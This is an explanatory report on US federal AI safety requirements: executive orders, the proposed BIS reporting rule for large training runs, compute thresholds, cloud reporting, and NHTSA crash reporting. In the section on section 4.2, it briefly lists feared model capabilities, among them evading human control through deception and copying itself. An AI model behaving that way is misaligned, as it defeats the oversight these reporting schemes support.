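# How US federal agencies implement AI safety reporting and standards requirements

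## How a federal AI requirement acquires legal force

Federal AI safety requirements are what the US government demands of companies that develop AI models, contractors that sell AI to the government, and agencies that use it. No single law contains them, and by December 2026 Congress had passed no general statute on the safety of AI models. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration has stayed with self-regulation while Congress remains at an impasse. Agencies instead use older statutes on export controls, defence production, consumer protection and government purchasing, and rely on guidance and voluntary agreements with companies for much of what those statutes don't cover. Some of these demands carry penalties, but others are requests, even when officials describe them as obligations.

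The best-known safety practice is red teaming, in which testers attack or provoke a model on purpose to find its flaws before anyone can exploit them. Since 2023 federal policy has also asked for:

- reports to the government, either on a schedule or after an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts without authorisation in a way that could;
- security measures that protect models and computer networks from theft and attack;
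- adherence to technical standards;
- audits by people outside the company;
- access for government testers before a model's release;
- licences, without which a company may not make certain exports.

### The ladder of instruments

A federal official who wants something from an AI developer can use one of seven instruments, which differ in whom they bind and how easily a successor can undo them.

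| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Everyone within its terms, companies included | Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down |
| Executive order | The president | Federal officials; companies only where a statute gives an agency power over them | Any later president revokes it |
| Agency rule | An agency with power under a statute | Companies and people within that statute's reach | The agency goes through rulemaking again, or a court or Congress overturns it |
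| OMB memorandum | The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Federal agencies | OMB replaces it |
| Contract clause | An agency and its supplier | The supplier that signs | The contract expires, or the parties change it |
| Guidance | Any agency | Nobody, unless a statute, rule or contract adopts it | The agency withdraws it |
| Voluntary agreement | The government and a company | Ordinarily nobody, in the sense that a court would enforce it | Either side walks away |

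Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress has granted them, so any binding demand they make on a company must be authorized by statute, unless the company has agreed to it by contract. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government compel companies to supply information about the industrial base. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports. Congress wrote neither as an AI safety law, and much of the legal argument over AI policy is about how broadly such statutes apply.

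An executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated, according to *Executive Orders*, a legal primer for members of Congress (Richards, 2021). To decide whether a president had the authority to act, courts use a test from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is greatest with Congress's authorisation, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest against Congress's expressed will. An order requiring AI developers to hand over information therefore has a much stronger legal basis if it relies on a statute such as the Defense Production Act.

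Most executive orders do not address companies. They "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", as a House committee observed in 1957 (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*). Executive Order 14409, the main federal order on advanced AI as of December 2026, assigns tasks only to officials, such as the Secretary of the Treasury and the Director of the National Security Agency, and none to developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). In it, President Donald Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases under fraud and hacking statutes already in force, so any punishment comes from those statutes. Section 3 rules out any reading of the order that would authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Under section 5, the order gives no one a right to enforce it against the government, and agencies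 must carry it out with money Congress has already provided.

Presidents can also issue and revoke executive orders quickly. By custom, OMB circulates a draft among agencies and the Justice Department checks its legality, but Richards notes that presidents have skipped these steps without legal consequence. The public has no right to comment. A later president can revoke an order with a signature, and President Joe Biden's order on AI safety, Executive Order 14110, lasted less than fifteen months. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how agencies act, a company can challenge what an agency does to carry out an order, but not the president's action itself.

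An agency rule is much closer to a statute. When an agency properly uses power that Congress has delegated to it, it "stands in the place of Congress and makes law", in the words of a 1987 appeals court decision quoted at the start of the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*.

OMB issues memoranda on how agencies should use and buy AI, but these do not directly bind software companies. A company becomes bound when it signs a contract in which an agency's contracting officer has included the same terms. A developer that sells nothing to the government is not bound by them.

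Guidance and voluntary agreements depend on developers' cooperation. In October 2026 three agencies published practices for handling incidents during the training of AI models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes these practices as voluntary, so a developer that ignores them breaks no law. Early access to models also depends on developers' consent, which Google, Microsoft and xAI gave in May 2026 when they agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The White House accord of September 2026 set out voluntary steps, including outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found that the White House had announced no mechanism to enforce it. The accord states that it may make sense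 over time to turn the steps into laws and regulations (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The legal force of one demand from autumn 2026 is unclear. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, declared that developers must report incidents involving their models and remedy the harm, and it called this a national security obligation. The statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Axios reporting relayed in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force also did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting a few days later, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A president cannot give a task force powers over companies that Congress never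 granted. A developer that failed to report an incident would risk the administration's displeasure, which may matter a great deal to a company with federal contracts or export business, but it would face a legal penalty only if a statute, rule or contract provided for one.

### How an agency makes a binding rule

The standard procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, comes from section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act. Presidents have added White House review. The Congressional Research Service's overview supports the following sequence.

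1. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency authority to write rules on a subject. Without one, the agency has nothing to build on, and it must later cite the authority in public.
2. The agency drafts the rule. If the rule is economically significant, the agency also prepares an analysis to show that the benefits justify the costs.
3. The agency sends a "significant" draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a part of OMB. Staff there check the draft against the president's policies, examine the cost-benefit analysis and collect the views of other agencies. President Ronald Reagan set up this central review in 1981, and an order that President Bill Clinton signed in 1993 still governs it. Trump extended it to most independent agencies in February 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*.
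4. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice states the legal authority and the terms or subject of the proposal.
5. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days and mostly through the website Regulations.gov. The agency must review what it receives and may change the proposal.
6. The agency publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose and with responses to the comments. A significant rule goes back to the White House for review before this step.
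7. The rule takes effect, in most cases no sooner than 30 days after publication.

The formal waiting periods total about two months, but drafting, review and responding to comments often stretch the process past a year, while AI developers release new models every few months. A rule that collects information from companies also needs separate clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Trump's "ten-for-one" policy on new regulations adds another hurdle.

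A proposed rule is not legally binding. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed a reporting rule for large AI training runs in 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

A court may set aside a final rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. Congress can overturn the rule with a fast-tracked joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act, or forbid the agency to spend money on enforcing it. An incoming administration that opposes the rule has a harder task because repealing a rule requires the same procedure as issuing one, and this durability is the main benefit an agency gets in return for the delay.

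### Exemptions for military, foreign affairs and export control matters

Several kinds of rule skip notice and comment, and AI policy falls into these exceptions unusually often. Under the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, Section 553 does not apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function of the United States, or agency management, loans, grants, benefits or contracts. The *Reg Map*, the federal government's guide to the process, adds interpretive rules, general statements of policy, and rules about an agency's internal organisation and procedure. An agency may also go straight to a final rule when it has good cause, meaning that the usual process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

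A document exempt from section 553's notice-and-comment procedure can still be legally binding. Guidance is exempt because it creates no new legal duty, but a rule on a military matter is exempt because Congress wanted the government to be able to move quickly or privately. Such a rule binds as firmly as any other, though the agency still needs a statute authorizing it. Section 553 also exempts contracts, but a separate procurement statute requires public comment on significant purchasing regulations.

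The scope of "foreign affairs" is disputed. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a notice that treated cross-border trade as a foreign affairs function, which would exempt a wide range of trade rules from the procedure. Lawyers who spoke to Export Compliance Daily (2025) expected judges to decide the scope for themselves, and one doubted that a court would give Rubio's view much weight. A former official thought the notice would change little for export controls in the near term, because those rules already had their own exemptions.

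For the Commerce Department, that exemption is in the statute itself and is broader than the one for foreign affairs. *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts export control functions from sections 553 through 559 of title 5, which contain the notice-and-comment procedure, and from sections 701 through 706, which contain the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. BIS can therefore publish a control that takes effect immediately, and an exporter cannot use the Act to argue in court that the control is arbitrary. An exporter can still raise constitutional objections and some claims that the department went beyond its statute, but these are harder to win.

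The same statute retains two checks. Section 4821 makes exceptions for certain penalty proceedings, in which the government must offer a hearing. The president must also notify one Senate and one House committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the export regulations and explain its intent and rationale. BIS often asks for comments even when it doesn't have to. Still, it can restrict the export of AI technology almost overnight, while an agency that wanted to impose a domestic incident-reporting requirement on developers would need to find a suitable statute and then, ordinarily, spend months on notice and comment.

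### What each agency can and cannot do

Six agencies recur in federal AI policy, and their powers are very uneven.

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes standards, test methods and guidance, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers, but NIST cannot order a company to follow its guidance or fine one that does not.
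- BIS can require export licences, by a general rule or by a letter to a single company, and can compel answers to surveys of defence-related industry, but it has no general power to license the release of a model inside the United States.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies about their own networks, but has no comparable authority over AI developers.
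- The National Security Agency (NSA) protects the government's most sensitive systems and decides which models pass the cyber threshold in Order 14409, but it cannot use that order to make a developer submit a model for assessment.
- OMB can bind agencies through its memoranda and can hold up their rules during review, but cannot regulate a private company directly.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to answer questions about their business and can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually cannot fine a first offender that has broken no specific rule or order.

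Because the FTC has power over deception, a company may break the law by telling the public that it follows a safety practice when it does not, even if the practice is optional. It is unclear whether the commission would bring such a case against a leading developer. Duball noted that after the September 2026 meeting, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the FTC.

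### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

The two main executive orders of the period share some tasks but differ in emphasis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), federal attention appears to have moved from AI safety, such as whether a model's behaviour is consistent with human values, towards AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

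- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Order 14110 on the first day of his second term.
- July 2025: Trump releases the AI Action Plan, which called for the removal of onerous regulations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
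- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) give it in *AISN #83*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.
- October 4, 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.
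- October 15, 2026: the task force adopts its charter, which starts a 120-day period, running to mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI.

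## Reports on large training runs and computing clusters

Section 4.2 was the part of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 that affected AI developers most directly. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on their largest models, and anyone with a very large computing cluster to report on its hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the program, sent out a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

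### What section 4.2 required

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave Commerce 90 days to impose the duty. Companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showed an intent to develop one, had to inform the government on an ongoing basis about:

- their current and planned training activities, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
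- who owned and held the model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's outputs, and how the company protected them;
- how the model performed in red teaming, and what the company had done to improve the results and the model's security.

Under a separate requirement, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, including individuals, had to report its existence, location and computing power.

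The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked across many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. BIS later gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to block these uses.

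NIST was supposed to write guidance on red teaming. Until it did, a company had to report only the results of any tests it had chosen to run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

Biden left Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough to report, and set interim thresholds. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

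The reporting requirements use computing power, or compute, as a stand-in for what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports this approach on the grounds that developers get more capable models through ever larger training runs, and that many of the resulting capabilities, such as automated hacking, are dangerous in the wrong hands. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test.

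### The power behind the duty

Commerce relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA). The section lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Congress specified that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Executive Order 13603 had already delegated the power to Commerce, which passed it to BIS.

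The government must keep companies' answers confidential unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence. Under Section 4.2, the public would therefore not have learned which companies had reported or what their tests had found.

The maximum fine for refusing to comply or for breaking the confidentiality rule is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The statute also allows up to a year in prison for wilful violations. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, so any real deterrent is the prospect of a criminal conviction.

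Whether section 705 covers AI safety tests is debatable. BIS made its case in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI and will need foundation models to stay competitive, so the government must know who is building these models and with what hardware. BIS said the government must also know whether the models are reliable enough for military products, where an accident could kill people, and whether they can withstand cyberattacks. It added that the government must prepare the defence industry for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons.

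Asking companies what they are building, and with what capacity, is close to an ordinary industrial survey. Asking for the results of tests of whether a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen fits the Act less naturally, because those tests concern misuse by outsiders more than industry's ability to supply the military. BIS answered that the results would show whether the government needed to invest in countermeasures. The Act's wording helps BIS, since it lets the president seek what is necessary or appropriate "in his discretion" and defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A company contesting the demand would still have had its best argument on misuse testing.

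Public comments on the proposal closed on October 11, 2024. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, to using computing thresholds to decide who must report. This objection concerns the design of the reporting requirement and would apply even under a different statute. Disputes over the reach of the DPA also predate AI policy. The Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress opposed Biden's use of the Act to expand clean energy production. It adds that some analysts think the Act distorts markets, while others consider it important for strengthening the industrial base.

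### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

BIS issued its first survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, and they had to answer it. But a single survey could not supply information "on an ongoing basis", as the order demanded. The rule that BIS proposed on September 11 would have turned the survey into a routine:

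1. Each quarter, a company checks whether it has carried out, or plans within six months, a training run above the threshold or the acquisition of a large cluster. If so, it notifies BIS by email. The deadlines are April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer. The questions must cover the subjects in section 4.2, but BIS may add others.
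3. If a notice or an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it.
4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days, and can ask for more time.
5. A company with no further activity to report confirms this every quarter. After seven such quarters in a row it can stop.

For instance, a company that planned to start a large run in September 2025 would have had to notify BIS by April 15, because the April notice covered plans up to October 15. The proposal gave BIS no power to delay or forbid a training run, and a company could have begun one while still answering questions about it.

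The reporting duty would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to anyone located in the United States, and to organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. BIS also defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres.

BIS kept the two headline numbers from the order but changed the conditions around them.

| Condition | Order 14110 (interim) | BIS proposal |
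|---|---|---|
| General models | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No single-site condition |

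The faster network requirement would have excluded some clusters, while removing the single-site condition could have brought in clusters spread over several buildings. Manufacturers often advertise speeds that assume "sparsity", a technique in which a chip skips calculations that involve zeros. BIS's wording prevented this assumption from doubling the stated speed of the same hardware.

The change from "model" to "training run" may have mattered more. Developers train a model in stages, first at length on large amounts of text and then to follow instructions or solve problems. BIS defined training to include all these stages but did not say whether a company must add up the operations from each stage. A model trained in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each exceeds the order's threshold, although neither stage does alone.

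BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The burden was so small that BIS planned to collect the reports under its existing clearance for industrial surveys, without revising that clearance's overall paperwork estimate. The burden was small partly because the model threshold was so high. BIS said that 10^26 operations was more than had been used to train "all or virtually all models in use".

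### How many chips make a reportable cluster

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models in 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, without sparsity. The number of chips that brings a cluster to the threshold is therefore:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below theoretical speed because chips wait for data and for one another. The last column of the table assumes 40 per cent of theoretical speed.

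| H100 chips | Reportable as a cluster? | Days to 10^26 operations at full speed | Days at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | At the threshold | 12 | 29 |
| 20,000 | No | 58 | 145 |
| 5,000 | No | 231 | 579 |

A company with 20,000 chips could avoid the cluster report but still have to report its model after about five months of training. A company with 5,000 chips would have to train for more than a year and a half, and by then its model would probably be obsolete. Far smaller groups could reach the order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, which 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would complete in about three days.

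The count of 100,000 also depends on numerical precision, which BIS did not specify when it counted "integer or floating-point operations." An H100 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers use for training, so 50,000 chips would reach the threshold at that precision. Faster chips also lower the count, to 40,000 for a chip two and a half times as fast as the H100.

Clusters have grown quickly since BIS made its proposal. Epoch AI, a research group, found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued to December 2026, the record is now about 16 times its August 2024 level. A fixed cluster threshold would now cover many more sites than the handful BIS had in mind.

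### The threshold and the models of 2026

Researchers expected the model threshold to become outdated in the same way. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations, the lower threshold in the European Union's AI Act, by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators who rely on training compute must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. BIS seems to have had raising the thresholds in mind, since it wrote that updating them might limit the number of additional companies affected.

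Anthropic's experience suggests that a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some advanced models. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also points to a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, so it is not low because those stages were left out. One reply to the post suggested that Anthropic's largest models of the year were probably above 10^26.

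If section 4.2 had still been in force with its interim threshold, some of the most capable models in the world would not have triggered a report. Better algorithms let developers get more from the same compute, so models trained with the amount of compute set as the threshold in 2023 become more capable each year. Commerce would have had to lower the threshold to keep covering models as dangerous as those the order's drafters worried about, but that would have brought in smaller companies. Limiting the scheme to 15 rich companies would have meant holding the threshold steady or raising it.

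Anthropic might still have had to report. A company with even one model above the threshold would have had to notify BIS and then answer questions about "any" dual-use foundation models. The proposed text did not limit those questions to models above 10^26, although BIS wrote in the introduction that it intended the requirements for models that met its technical conditions. A company would also have had to notify BIS if it acquired a large cluster. But many developers rent their computing power, and BIS did not explain whether a company that rents a cluster "comes into possession" of it or only the owner does.

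Kaplan's figures weaken the case for using compute as the only trigger, but they do not make it useless. *Training Compute Thresholds* had already recommended that regulators update such thresholds and combine them with other measures. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company set limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a given milestone. Loss falls when algorithms improve, even if compute stays the same, but it does not reflect what a model learns in later training. Kaplan identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. A government that adopted loss as a measure would also need companies to disclose it, which they rarely do.

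### Foreign customers of cloud providers

A reporting duty on US developers would not cover a developer abroad who rents American chips over the internet. Biden addressed this in sections 4.2(c) and (d) of the order, using a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. He relied on the emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad.

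The order directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large AI model with potential for cyberattacks. Each report would name the customer and disclose the training run. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the order's interim definition. A customer who trained the same model more slowly on a cluster too small to meet that definition would not have been reported.

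The order also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services. A US provider would have had to bar any reseller that did not pass on reports of such training runs, and ensure that resellers verified their foreign customers' identities. The records would have included customers' names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses used to access the account. Without these checks, a buyer could have avoided being reported by buying the same service through a reseller.

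Commerce proposed a rule for cloud providers in January 2024 but had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order a year later. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs. It did not affect Executive Order 13984, the earlier basis for the planned identity checks, which Trump had signed in the last days of his first term. The proposal was never binding, so cloud providers never had to report foreign training runs under it.

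### What remains after the revocation

Trump rescinded Order 14110 in January 2025 with Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two months earlier, AGORA's policy database entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) had listed the BIS rule as not finalised. BIS does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the rule since, and no quarterly notice ever came due.

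The revocation did not repeal section 705, however. BIS had also cited the DPA itself and Executive Order 13603, neither of which depends on Order 14110. Commerce could send AI developers another mandatory survey, as it does in other industries, without a new statute. A standing quarterly reporting requirement would take longer, because BIS would probably have to go through rulemaking again.

Any such survey would rest on the DPA, most of which expires unless Congress renews it, as it has done for provisions of the Act at least 53 times since 1950. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists a few permanent sections, but section 705, codified as section 4555 of title 50, is not among them. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. If Order 14110 and its reporting rule had still been in force, BIS would have lost its power to demand reports during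 the lapse.

Congress has since relied on short extensions. One moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap spending bill, then moved it to December 11, 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Section 705 was therefore still in force on December 5, 2026, with six days left.

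A bill before Congress, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would extend the Act for longer, until September 30, 2031, and raise the maximum fine under section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also bar the president from using that section to collect sensitive personal information, and create a subcommittee on emerging technology that must consider AI, among other fields. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

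## Crash and injury reports for vehicles and medical devices that use AI

Two federal agencies require companies to report harm that involves AI, under laws that Congress wrote for cars and medical devices. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected reports on crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions from makers of medical devices, some of which use AI. Both requirements are in force, unlike the proposed rule on large training runs. NHTSA has penalised a company for leaving a crucial fact out of its reports.

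### The Standing General Order

NHTSA gets its power from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which lets it require, "by general or special order, any person to file reports" (49 U.S.C. § 30166). NHTSA used this power in June 2021 to issue Standing General Order 2021-01, which binds only the companies that the agency names and serves with a copy. The order covered 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The list attached to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) includes carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of chips and software, such as Nvidia.

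The order covers Level 2 driver assistance systems and automated driving systems, which are Levels 3 to 5 on the same industry scale. A Level 2 system can steer, brake and accelerate at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. An automated driving system can do all of the driving in at least some circumstances. NHTSA asks for more reports on automated driving systems because they drive without a human's involvement.

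| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow-away, but none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
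| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

A crash counts for reporting if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. NHTSA chose that window to allow for the handover between machine and driver, when the driver may be unsure who is in control. A vehicle can also be "involved" without touching anything, for instance if it brakes suddenly and allegedly causes two other cars to collide.

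The five-day period starts when a company has notice of the crash. Notice includes unverified allegations from any source, such as a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, so a company cannot wait to finish its own investigation before reporting.

The order's reporting deadline for an injury crash depends on whether someone was taken to hospital, which is easy to establish, rather than on how badly they say they were hurt. In October 2026, a pickup truck's trailer scraped a stationary Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta, and a passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries, according to the company's report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo filed that crash under the five-day rule. A month earlier, a car had rear-ended another stationary Waymo in Atlanta, and the Waymo's passenger alleged a moderate injury. Waymo filed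 the earlier crash under the slower monthly rule, according to The Machine Record.

### Changes since 2025

The current version of the order took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. Under the previous version, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital trip or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and had to update the report after ten days. They now have five days to report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. It also notes that most companies contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly noteworthy crash.

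NHTSA dropped several other requirements:

- reports of Level 2 crashes in which a tow-away was the only trigger;
- reports of minor bumps in which another vehicle hit an automated one and caused little damage;
- separate reports from every company connected with a crash, unless they have different information;
- monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, criticised the loss of the tow-away reports and argued that the department should be strengthening the program. Without the empty monthly reports, NHTSA also no longer has a signed statement that a silent company had no crashes.

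In spring 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on continuing the program and received fourteen, most of them supportive. It left the order unchanged, declining to add near misses because that would increase the burden and rejecting independent verification of reports because that would delay them. The agency plans to write the order into regulations.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid control number from OMB. The last three-year approval for the crash reports dated from March 6, 2023, and in May 2026 NHTSA was asking for a "reinstatement". If the approval lapsed, a company accused of missing a report during the gap might have had a defence.

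### What the counts can and cannot show

NHTSA expects about 3,704 new reports a year on driver assistance and 5,425 on automated driving. About 2,810 of the automated driving reports would fall under the five-day rule and the rest under the monthly one. The agency wrote in May that its estimate for driver assistance matched the number of reports it had been receiving.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, gives the most recent tally: 43 crashes of Tesla robotaxis between July 2025 and September 2026, 24 of them without a safety monitor in the car. Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, had filed more than 2,700 reports since 2021. In the first nine months of 2026, Tesla's driver assistance was involved in 950 crashes in which an air bag deployed.

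None of these numbers is a crash rate, because companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile had fallen. NHTSA defends the omission by saying that the order is an early-warning system for defects, not a scorecard, and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal want every company to report mileage. They argued in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that the government cannot otherwise check claims such as Tesla's that its Full Self-Driving software is ten times safer than a human driver. Tesla counts a crash against the software only if the software was on within the five seconds before the crash,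 while the federal order uses 30 seconds.

Comparisons between companies are also unreliable because some know far more about their crashes than others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with good remote data may report more crashes because it learns of more of them. Ford, by contrast, learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia from federal investigators a month later, according to National Transportation Safety Board findings cited by Consumer Reports (2026). Ford collected vehicle data to evaluate its BlueCruise system but had not designed the data collection program to transmit information about crashes. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to look for crashes wherever they have the technical means. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, which gives companies little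 reason to improve their crash detection.

Duplicate reports are a smaller problem. One crash can produce several reports if a company files updates or more than one company reports it. NHTSA adds an identifier to help users match these reports, but the match can fail if a company enters the vehicle identification number incorrectly.

A company may claim confidentiality for three fields in a crash report: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. Senators wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts such details. Redacting the narrative can hide facts that appear nowhere else. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote Tesla employee was driving the robotaxi, and in two of them only the narrative revealed it.

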